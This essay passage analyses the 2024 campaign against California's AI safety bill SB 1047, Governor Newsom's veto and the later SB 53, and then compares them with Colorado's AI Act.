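The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, describes an early version of the bill. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could not rule this out would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety plan, and refrain from training it if an unreasonable risk remained. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

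Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, mostly to answer critics. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, described the version that the legislature passed in August:

| | March 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or likely to perform as well as such models | Above a computing threshold and costing more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune (adapt with further training) |
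| Standard of safety | Reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, or add safeguards | Take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling critical harm |
| Formal statement | To a new state agency, under penalty of perjury | To the attorney general, with no criminal penalty for perjury |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers | Nine-member board, with enforcement left to the attorney general |

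### Who opposed it, and when

Until May, the only opponents on record were trade associations. The committee's April analysis lists nine, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, but no AI developer or investment firm. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill favoured the largest existing models. A coalition of associations warned of a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21.

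The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) then took the lead. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published on June 19, Midha (2024) said that founders and investors felt "blindsided" and told listeners to call their Assembly members before the August vote. An open letter from a16z followed, as did one organized by the startup incubator Y Combinator. On July 1, Wiener (2024) replied to both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that the outline had been public since September, that Y Combinator had been among the first groups he consulted in 2023, and that a16z had become involved later. By mid-July, Goldman found, well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun had also come out against the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice admitted that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

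The campaign peaked in August. Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers opposing the bill, and more than 130 startup founders signed Y Combinator's letter, according to The Markup (2024). On August 2, a16z (2024) sent Wiener a 14-page legal critique. On August 6, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published an article in *Fortune*, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024), and the venture capital trade association, NVCA (2024), sent the Assembly a letter opposing the bill.

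Members of Congress, who seldom comment on state bills, also joined the campaign. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener a letter on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called a rare move. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill the next day, and OpenAI did so soon afterward.

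The bill still passed the Assembly by a wide margin. The Senate then gave final approval by 29 to 9, with eight more votes against the bill than in May, even though it had become weaker. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

The venture capitalists joined the campaign after the bill passed the Senate by a wide margin, though its outline had been public for about nine months. This timing fits Meyer and Staggenborg's expectation that opponents mobilize when a movement begins to succeed. But a vote that brought the bill close to becoming law would have alarmed investors regardless of who had sponsored it.

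### How well the arguments fit the bill

Y Combinator told founders in a letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a mistaken prediction would not be a crime. The firm a16z argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to guesses about unlikely disasters and would fear prosecution for leaving one out. The legislature removed the criminal penalty in August.

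Midha objected that a fixed threshold would soon cover small companies, because training gets cheaper and more efficient. The $100 million minimum answers much of this objection, since fewer models of a given size cost that much as computing gets cheaper. Midha had a better point when he asked whether costs such as salaries and failed training runs counted. In August a16z added that at least three models already exceeded one of the bill's thresholds, up from none sixteen months earlier. But that threshold applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, and a16z had counted the computing used to train models from scratch.

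The longest dispute was over open models, which their developers release for anyone to download and change. Opponents said that the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would make such releases impossible, since no developer can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener said that the requirement applied only to models within the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. a16z replied, citing the bill's definitions, that this limit applied only to modified copies. According to Kohler's summary, the shutdown requirement in the bill as passed covered only models "controlled by the developer". The opponents' complaint had some basis in the text of early August but much less by the end of the month.

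Some claims about the bill were wrong. Midha said in June that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" serve any of the listed dangerous purposes. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty, a passage a16z quoted in August. Not every critic was repeating industry arguments. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, supported AI regulation in general but objected to the bill's effect on open-source software, as Roll Call (2024) reported.

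The amendments won over some people, including Anthropic, which had asked for changes and moved to measured support. Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo acknowledged the changes in an August 19 letter but still opposed the bill. Eight business and policy groups also opposed it on August 27 in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, complaining that CalCompute had shrunk to a feasibility study. In June, Midha had called for "zero liability at the model layer", which no amendment could provide without ending the bill's main purpose. Most of the organized opposition objected to any regulation of AI model development.

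### Did talking points pass from a16z to Pelosi?

The makers of a documentary about SB 1047, who favoured the bill, compared the statements against it and concluded that a16z's arguments had passed to Li, then to members of Congress and finally to Pelosi. *Lies and deception* (2024), which the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote, gives a similar account and says that false claims were "laundered" through more reputable people. Lovely also favoured the bill. The chain can be tested because most of the statements are public and dated, and several cite their sources:

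| August 2024 | Statement | Relevant sources it cites |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a16z to Wiener | Its own March filing on open models; a news story about Meta in Europe |
| 6 | Li in *Fortune* | None of the bill's other opponents |
| 7 | Lofgren to Wiener | A federal report on open models; a Stanford paper; the same news story about Meta |
| 15 | Eight House Democrats to Newsom | Li |
| 16 | Pelosi | Lofgren, the eight House Democrats and Li |
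| Soon after | OpenAI | Pelosi and the House members |
| 27 | Eight business and policy groups to Newsom | The House members |

The first link, from a16z to Li, rests on circumstantial evidence. The firm had invested in Li's AI startup, World Labs, which she did not mention in the article. Li's article appeared four days after a16z's letter and also objected to kill switches. It defended "little tech", a phrase that a16z's founders had used in July as the title of a political agenda. But "kill switch" was already in the Senate committee's April analysis, so Li could have taken it from there or from the general debate. Her argument was also somewhat different, because a16z mainly warned that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism, while Li warned that programmers would not build on software that might disappear. Her concern for universities predated a16z's campaign. The April analysis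 quotes her on the public sector's lack of computing resources, in support of CalCompute. The investment gave Li a possible motive and a16z a possible way to influence her, but it does not show that either affected the article.

The second link, from Li to Congress, is doubtful for Lofgren and well documented for the letter of August 15. Lofgren wrote one day after Li's article appeared and did not cite it, although Lofgren's argument about kill switches, that no entrepreneur would build on a system whose developer could "pull the plug", was very close to Li's. More evidence suggests a connection between Lofgren and a16z. Both cited the same article from The Verge about Meta withholding a model from Europe, and used it to argue that companies might avoid California. Suppose that a shared briefing would produce this overlap 40 percent of the time and independent drafting 15 percent. An observer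 who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would then put the probability of a shared briefing at 73 percent. Even then, a16z might not be the source, because Meta or a trade association could have supplied the article to both.

Lofgren also had material that did not come from the California campaign. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, asked for comments on open models. Both a16z and the US Chamber of Commerce responded in March. In July the agency advised against restricting such models for the time being, and Lofgren cited its report. Lofgren and the other House members also wrongly claimed that the bill required companies to follow voluntary federal guidance. *Lies and deception* quotes Gandhi's objection that it did not. The March version did require this, so they may have been working from an old text.

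Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* preserves the press release in which Pelosi cited Lofgren, the House letter and Li's article, though they may not have changed her mind. She also argued that Congress was already working on the issue. Astral Codex Ten repeated a rumour, which it called conspiratorial, that Pelosi wanted to keep Wiener from competing with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. If the rumour were true, her opposition would have had little to do with AI safety advocacy.

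After August 16, the clearest cases of borrowing were companies and trade groups citing politicians. OpenAI cited the members of Congress, as did SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations that asked for a veto on August 30. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Representative Ro Khanna. The best evidence of direct copying from a16z comes from outside the chain, in an *Open Letter* that was collecting signatures for a veto in September and repeated a sentence from a16z's June letter almost word for word.

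Allies in a political campaign routinely share arguments. If a16z did start the chain, the campaign would look more like elite-led mobilization, with a few well-connected people supplying the arguments that others used. That would still leave open why a16z acted, and the provocation claim depends on its motive.

### Signs that the sponsors provoked it

Many opponents attacked the people behind the bill. Some criticized their ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Some of its members and donors treat AI as a threat to human survival. Goldman reported that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". After the veto, the newsletter From the New World linked the Center for AI Safety to effective altruist donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency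 exchange.

The policy writer Dean Ball made the fullest case in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which said that Hendrycks's group had drafted the bill "in all but name" after receiving nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder. Open Philanthropy had also funded campaigns for more housing, a cause on which Wiener was a leader. Ball thought this history explained why Wiener trusted a small group of advocates while nearly everyone else in AI objected. The bill had wider support than that. An ironworkers' union and a local chapter of the progressive group Indivisible supported it by April, and Californians favoured it by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

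These attacks show that the sponsors' identity angered some opponents and helped rally others, but not that it caused the opposition. Neither the long letter from a16z nor Lofgren's letter mentions effective altruism. This omission is weak evidence either way, because opponents might have left it out of formal letters because it was irrelevant to them or because it would not persuade legislators.

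Fear that other states would copy the bill appears more often, and it appears in the opponents' own documents. Midha predicted "a ripple effect throughout other states, and then this will be a national battle". Ball warned of a "Sacramento Effect", in which California would set rules for the whole country as the European Union does for much of the world. Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, worried in *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* that other governments would imitate the bill. This fear explains why investors in many places would fight a state law, and safety advocacy made the bill a plausible model for others. But any ambitious California law on AI could have raised the same fear.

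New lobbying capacity should be the easiest effect to measure, because companies must report their spending, but their reports don't show how much they spent on SB 1047. *Lies and deception* reports that a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, according to KQED, but it was also lobbying against a bill on discrimination by AI at the time. Google spent almost $11 million on influencing state government from July through September 2024, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. LAist (2024) connects this to a fight over whether Google should pay news outlets for their content. Amazon's filing for October to December 2024, after the veto, lists SB 1047 with five other bills and alcohol policy (reproduced by California Target Book).

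### Would other sponsors have met the same campaign?

Goldman reported that Hendrycks thought venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". If he was right, his organization's advocacy caused little of their opposition. Hendrycks had an interest in saying so, but some comparisons support him.

Wiener has recalled that cable and telephone companies opposed his earlier bill on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, by insisting that the issue belonged to the federal government, as opponents of SB 1047 later did. Those companies were different from the investors and AI developers who fought SB 1047, so the case shows only that technology bills can attract this kind of resistance without any involvement from AI safety groups.

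The discrimination bill, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed in the same session, is a closer match. It had little to do with catastrophic risk, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it too. In 2025 Bauer-Kahan took up a bill on companion chatbots for children. Tech Policy Press found that Chamber of Progress and TechNet, both on the April 2024 list of SB 1047's opponents, each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. They also bought advertisements against AI bills. The trade associations and the largest companies would therefore almost certainly have opposed SB 1047 no matter who sponsored it.

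The baseline for a16z is harder to estimate. The firm was disputing AI regulation before the bill existed. In November 2023 it wrote to President Biden claiming that researchers had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how AI models reach their outputs. Martin Casado, one of its partners, later retracted that claim. In March 2024 the firm defended open models in a filing to a federal agency. It would have opposed a California bill that threatened such models, whoever wrote it. But without the safety movement, there might have been no such bill, because Bauer-Kahan and the unions wanted rules on how companies use AI, while the idea of making developers responsible for catastrophes came from the safety movement.

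The effect of the sponsors' identity should therefore be estimated separately from the effect of the bill's content. If a consumer group had sponsored the same text, opponents could not have used their jokes about effective altruism, but the opposition would probably have changed little otherwise. The sponsors also attracted some support that others could not have. Astral Codex Ten gives Hendrycks much of the credit for the endorsement by Elon Musk, whose company xAI he advised on safety. If the sponsors had chosen a bill without liability for developers, the opposition would probably have been smaller. In 2025 two of the three sponsors backed Wiener's narrower SB 53, and a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis lists only two groups fully opposed.

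Astral Codex Ten also tested opponents' claims against share prices. Prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law just before the veto. If it had threatened the industry as severely as opponents said, the veto should have raised AI share prices by about a third of the expected damage. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Shares like these often move by two percent in a day for no clear reason, so the test can rule out only an expected loss of more than about six percent. It also doesn't cover the private startups that a16z owns. Still, it suggests that investors saw little danger to the large companies, which may have opposed the bill as much for the precedent it would set as for its cost.

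### What each side thinks it could have avoided

Ball mainly criticized Wiener for consulting too few people. In Washington, Senate leaders had invited more than 150 people with a wide range of views to a series of forums in the autumn of 2023, and Ball thought this had calmed the debate. Ng told Goldman that Wiener had listened to him but that the changes did not address his concerns. Wiener replied to such criticism by citing hundreds of conversations with experts, founders and companies, and said in July that neither Y Combinator nor a16z had yet sent him detailed proposals. Both accounts can be true, because Wiener offered early consultation but the firms that became his fiercest opponents had little reason to take part before the bill looked likely to pass. Wider consultation might have produced a better text in February, but it is less clear that it would have satisfied a16z.

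After the veto, Ball suggested dividing the bill into smaller ones on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Some safety advocates were threatening to ally with unions and other critics of technology, and Ball warned them against it. Astral Codex Ten answered that the sponsors had already weakened the bill and that opponents had ignored the concessions, so Ball should show that a weaker bill would win anyone over. "Ignored" is too strong, given Anthropic's change of position, but the letters from House members and trade groups in late August broadly support the complaint. Opponents also provoked a reaction, because their campaign against a moderate bill pushed some safety advocates toward allies who wanted much stricter rules.

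Air Street, which opposed the bill, thought its own side had relied on weak arguments, especially the claim that big companies were using regulation to crush competitors. Those companies had not lobbied for the bill, and the argument became weaker still when OpenAI, Google and Meta later opposed it outright. Air Street also said that opponents had spent their time on X (formerly Twitter) while safety groups built research organizations and got to know lawmakers. It urged opponents to stop attacking safety advocates' motives, write serious rebuttals and propose policies of their own. Astral Codex Ten gave nearly the opposite explanation for the bill's defeat, arguing that its wealthy opponents had been building political influence for decades. Newsom's donor Ron Conway, for instance, had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. Opponents may well have been weak in the early public argument,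 which Air Street was describing, and strong in private influence at the end of the campaign, which Astral Codex Ten was describing.

### Which kinds of provocation the evidence supports

The opposition predated SB 1047. Trade associations were already fighting technology bills, and a16z had taken its case against AI rules to the White House. Supporters of the stronger provocation claim could reply that the Biden administration's AI policy was partly a result of safety advocacy, as Ball argued. If so, the movement as a whole would be responsible for more of the opposition, but that claim covers years of work by many groups, and testing it would require evidence from 2022 and 2023.

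There is good evidence that the bill enlarged the opposition. Within three months of the Senate vote, investors, founders and members of Congress with no earlier role in the fight were campaigning against it, and they cited the bill as the reason in their documents. Some of this was baseline opposition that any serious bill on AI models would have met. The rest was backlash, but the lobbying records are too mixed to estimate its size. Comparison with other bills suggests that the bill's content mattered much more than who sponsored it.

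The evidence that the bill hastened the opposition is weaker. Midha's appeal to act before August shows that a16z timed its mobilization of California founders to the legislative calendar. But the firm was already lobbying federal officials, so the bill may have drawn it into state politics sooner without making it politically active any sooner overall.

Opponents singled out SB 1047 because it placed duties on model developers, an idea that came from safety advocates. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that September, according to From the New World, and none had faced a campaign like this one.

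AI safety advocacy did little to shape the form of the opposition. Letters, hired lobbyists, friendly articles and appeals to a governor are ordinary methods of business lobbying, and only the attacks on effective altruism were specific to this bill. In December 2024 Casado told a conference that he no longer wanted to drive the debate on AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). But he said this after his side had won, so it is poor evidence of what he or his firm would do next.

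## The veto of SB 1047 and the law that followed it

Even if SB 1047 provoked the campaign against it, Governor Newsom might have vetoed the bill even if investors and members of Congress had not joined the campaign that summer. CalMatters reported that he vetoed about 18 percent of the nearly 1,000 bills that the legislature passed in the final days of its 2024 session. The campaign's effect on the veto depends on how much higher than that the chance of a veto of SB 1047 already was before the campaign grew.

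### What Newsom said

On May 29, 2024, eight days after the state Senate passed the bill, Newsom told an AI event in San Francisco that California could endanger its position "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase the shiny object". *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI* (White, 2024) reported that he would not take a side on SB 1047. He also said it mattered that AI's own inventors were asking for regulation.

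By mid-September the bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. At a Salesforce conference, he expressed worry about its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to Fortune (2024). He said that the bill had "created its own weather system" and that a decision like this "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

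In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made three main objections. Because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to everything a large model did, even outside high-risk settings. And it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI capabilities are heading. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

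Few people took the first objection at face value. Aaronson called it disingenuous in *Sad times for AI safety*. The legislative tracking firm MultiState, in *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, found it puzzling, since Wiener had negotiated several rounds of amendments and nobody had reported that the governor took part or made his views known.

A veto message is weak evidence of a governor's motives. Newsom would have written about safety and innovation whether arguments or donors had persuaded him, so his message does little to show which did. His later conduct is more informative. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the developers of the largest models, so his objection that SB 1047 covered only those models cannot have been decisive. His demand for evidence is more credible as a motive, because he appointed a group of experts on the day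 of the veto and later signed a bill that followed their advice.

### Four explanations for the veto

If industry pressure decided the matter, Newsom should have had strong reasons to please technology companies and should have given way on other bills they opposed. He did have strong reasons. The industry and the businesses it supports made up 30 percent of California's economy in 2022 and paid $56 billion in taxes, according to business-lobby figures in Government Technology's *How Big Tech Won Big Against Regulation in California This Year*. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election. One was Ron Conway, who owned stakes in several AI companies and reportedly lobbied hard against SB 1047, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon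 Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quoted the investor Kim-Mai Cutler as saying that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with "that much organized local opposition".

Other bills fit this explanation less well. That year Newsom signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. Chamber of Progress also opposed a law he signed on deceptive election content. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the number of AI bills signed in 30 days as 17, though it lists 18. Most of them regulate particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes or decisions by health insurers. One requires developers to publish information about their training data, so Newsom was willing to impose some duties on AI developers. Ordinary industry opposition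 was evidently not enough to produce a veto. But the campaign against SB 1047 was much bigger, and these comparisons cannot show how Newsom would respond to pressure on that scale.

Letters from national Democrats are the second candidate, and wording from one of them reappears in the veto message. Lofgren's August 7 letter to Wiener supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words to describe the work of a federal agency. Suppose a phrase like this had a 20 percent chance of appearing in the message if its drafters had worked from Lofgren's letters, and a 1 percent chance otherwise. An observer who had thought the two cases equally likely would then be 95 percent sure that the drafters had used the letters. The real probability should be somewhat lower, because both texts could have borrowed from an earlier federal document.

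Newsom's use of Lofgren's wording does not show that she changed his mind, and he rejected one of her main arguments. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) sent him a copy of a letter arguing that states should leave the subject to Congress, but his veto message defended California's right to act. He also did not mention the damage to open-source software that the House members had stressed. The letters may have mattered more as political cover. Nancy Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, praised the veto within an hour. If she opposed the bill because Wiener wanted her seat in Congress, as many people suspected, her part of the pressure was not backlash against AI safety.

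Newsom's national ambitions are the hardest explanation to test, because they could have pushed him either way. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for someone considering a run for president. But Californians favoured the bill by more than two to one, and more than 125 people in the entertainment industry, many of them prominent Democrats, had asked him to sign it. In 2026, NBC News' *Gavin Newsom takes a populist turn on AI* described a more critical stance toward the industry ahead of a possible 2028 campaign. If his ambitions explain both the veto and the later shift, we still need to explain why donors mattered more than voters in 2024.

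The remaining possibility is that Newsom had already concluded that the bill was badly designed, or that laws like it were unwise. If so, he would be expected to have made similar remarks before the campaign, made similar decisions on other bills, and signed a bill once Wiener changed the design. He did all three. He gave his warning in May, three weeks before a16z publicly appealed to founders, although trade associations had been lobbying since at least April. He vetoed a bill to require human operators in self-driving trucks in 2023, and another the day before he vetoed SB 1047. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* reported that in 2025 he urged the state's privacy regulator to scale back its rules on automated decisions.

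Some independent critics also thought the bill was poorly designed. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, wrote that it was "biting off more than it could chew" and that hardly anyone had debated its rules on checking the identity of data-centre customers. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, attributed part of the uproar to early provisions, such as the perjury penalties, that the legislature later removed. If Newsom decided in the spring, he may have been judging a version of the bill that had been amended by September. He apparently never asked for changes, which is slight evidence against design being his main concern, since a governor who wants a better bill can usually get amendments.

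### How much the campaign mattered

The best evidence would be records of the decision as it developed. A staff memo from early June recommending a veto would suggest that the later campaign was unnecessary. A recommendation to sign that was reversed after the House members' letters or a call from Conway would be nearly conclusive evidence that pressure mattered. Dated drafts of the veto message could show when each reason first appeared, and former aides could testify about which calls changed the discussion.

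Little of this is public. In April 2025 the governor's office released Newsom's calendars for September to December 2024, the period that includes the veto, according to *How focused is Gavin Newsom on his job?*, a CalMatters article on LAist. The calendars omit personal and political events, and many hours are labeled only "work time". The law protects his emails from disclosure. Even a clear entry can prove little. The 2025 calendars list a June call with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. But Varian, in *How corporate leaders and donors shaped Newsom’s biggest policy pivots*, could not establish what they discussed, and the governor's office would not confirm whether scheduled meetings had taken place.

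Any rough estimate of how much the provoked part of the campaign raised the chance of a veto depends on what the chance would have been without it. With the campaign under way, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, which implies about a 67 percent chance of a veto. If the chance would otherwise have been 18 percent, the rate for late bills in 2024, the provoked part of the campaign added 49 points, or nearly three-quarters of the total. If Newsom's reluctance had already raised the chance to 50 percent, the provoked part added 17 points, or about a quarter. His remarks in May and the truck vetoes make the higher baseline more plausible. The campaign probably made a veto more likely, but Newsom may well have vetoed the bill anyway.

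### The working group and SB 53

When Newsom announced the veto, he also said three academics would help lead an effort to design "workable guardrails" for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Teri Olle, whose organization had co-sponsored the bill, told Politico she doubted the effort would produce "anything meaningful". Li replied that leaving out the people who build AI would be stranger.

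Olle was too pessimistic. The group's final report, in June 2025, warned that AI could cause "irreversible harms" without safeguards and that its contribution to chemical, biological and nuclear risks had grown, according to Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025). Wiener had introduced a modest bill, SB 53, early that year to protect whistleblowers and revive CalCompute. In July he amended it to require developers to disclose their safety practices. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that the bill enacted the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

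| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to take reasonable care against critical harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down models the developer controls | Required | Not required |
| Yearly audit by an outside party | Required | Not required |
| Identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Required | Not required |
| Public safety plan | Required | Required |
| Reports of serious safety incidents to the state | Required | Required |
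| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

The largest loss was liability. Under SB 1047 as passed, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it spent on computing to train the model, and a later one up to 30 percent. For a model with a $100 million computing bill, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and imposes them for failures to disclose, report or follow a plan. But negligence law already obliges developers to take reasonable care, and anyone injured by a model can sue under it, which Kohler and Klaus give as a reason not to overstate the difference. SB 1047 would have spelled out that duty for AI and let the state enforce it before a private victim came forward.

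Developers' positions changed along with the bill's text. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 measured support only after amendments, endorsed SB 53. The other major developers did not publicly oppose it, according to Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025). That did not amount to support, and OpenAI wrote to Newsom that consistent federal rules would be better. Still, OpenAI's position had shifted since 2024. On the day of the SB 1047 veto, it had offered to work with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), a list that left out catastrophic risk.

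Much of this movement came from changes in the bill rather than in opponents' views. In their August 2024 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo had named the parts of SB 1047 they could support: CalCompute, whistleblower protection and public reporting. SB 53 contains all three, along with two of the three smaller measures that Ball proposed the day after the veto. It leaves out the third, audits. Wiener had in effect written the law that opponents said they would accept. Newsom's staff negotiated with companies that had concerns, and some safety advocates complained that the result was too accommodating. "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," Newsom said.

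### Did the defeat help or hurt?

After the veto, Wiener told Politico that if the bill's failure led to real policy, it would be "a win in the long run". Olle thought the state had thrown away its best chance. Both can claim to have been right. Olle can point out that the later law, SB 53, is weaker than SB 1047 and came a year later, while Wiener can point out that it is a considerable gain over having no California law on catastrophic risk.

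Neither comparison is the right way to judge the advocates. The stronger law was possible only because they had proposed it, so its defeat cannot by itself count as harm they caused. Critics have to argue that another strategy would have done better, and the obvious one is proposing a bill like SB 53 in 2024. There is some support for this. Newsom signed the disclosure law on training data that September, and both Ball and the House members had spoken well of transparency. However, it is easy to praise a mild measure when the alternative is a strict one. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to hold the House members to their words by asking them to lead on the provisions they had endorsed, as MacKenzie described in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

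The claim that the defeat helped the later law is better documented. Public records show that Newsom announced the working group in the same release as the veto, that its report came out in June 2025, and that the disclosure duties entered Wiener's bill the next month. They don't show whether Newsom would have convened experts without SB 1047, since his agencies had already been studying AI's risks to infrastructure under a September 2023 order. National politics may also have helped the bill. By June 2025 Republicans in Congress were proposing to ban state AI regulation for ten years, which gave Newsom, a Democrat with national ambitions, a reason to sign an AI bill.

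Company records could show which of these accounts is right. If executives accepted SB 53 in 2025 because they feared another liability bill, the earlier fight made the law easier to pass. If their plans from early 2024 show that they would have tolerated a disclosure bill then, the fight delayed the law by a year and gained little. If the records show that they would have fought even a disclosure bill in 2024, that would suggest SB 1047 changed what they considered reasonable.

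New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is the nearest comparison from another state. Like California's later law, it requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it contains no shutdown requirement. New York had not fought over a bill like SB 1047, but its legislators had watched California do so. The resemblance is good evidence that lawmakers learned which provisions could become law, but it cannot show whether they needed a defeat to learn this.

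## Colorado's AI Act and earlier industries that asked for federal preemption

Safety groups co-sponsored SB 1047, so the fight over it cannot show how much opposition an AI law meets without their involvement. Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the California legislature. The Colorado law addressed discrimination rather than catastrophe. If businesses fought it about as hard as they fought SB 1047, much of the opposition in California would probably have arisen no matter who wrote the bill, and safety advocacy is responsible for less of it. Older industries that asked Congress to override state laws offer another comparison.

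### What the Colorado law required

SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, covered "high-risk" systems, which make or weigh heavily in decisions about a person's job, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), companies that develop or use such systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of traits such as race, age or disability.

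An employer that used AI to rank job applicants, for instance, would have had to adopt a risk management policy, assess the system's effects and review the system every year. It would also have had to tell applicants about the AI and let rejected applicants correct false data and appeal, with human review where feasible. A company that did all this would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and Byte Back (2024), a blog on privacy law, noted that some small businesses were exempt from several duties.

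### Who wrote it and who lobbied on it

The act grew out of privacy law. Its main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, said in the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026) that he had sponsored Colorado's consumer privacy law in 2021 and turned to AI after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 he joined a group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states, led by Senator James Maroney of Connecticut. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy nonprofit, ran the group's meetings. The two senators coordinated their drafts, and Rodriguez's bill closely followed Maroney's. Rodriguez's bill originally had a section on general-purpose AI models, the kind that most concern safety groups, but the sponsors dropped it to narrow the bill and answer objections.

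The comparison is useful only if safety groups stayed out of the Colorado bill, and they appear to have done so. Colorado lobbyists register their position on each bill. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of that register, lists more than 80 organizations, none of them an AI safety group. Only Consumer Reports registered in support. The witness list for a May 4 House hearing, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024), also includes no safety group and only one supporter. Safety advocates may have helped indirectly by raising alarm about AI in 2023, but Rodriguez credits ChatGPT and Congress's failure to pass a privacy law.

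Businesses lobbied on the bill from the start. About ten companies and business groups registered against it at some point, including the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and, the day before it passed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Far more registered in favor of amending it, among them Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, the trade association TechNet, hospitals, insurers, banks and airlines. The state's main union federation, the Colorado AFL-CIO, also opposed the bill at first. It probably thought the bill was too weak, since it defended the law a year later. Neither a16z nor OpenAI appears in the register. The bill passed both chambers within a month of its introduction, by 23 to 11 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House.

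### Two years of delay, then repeal

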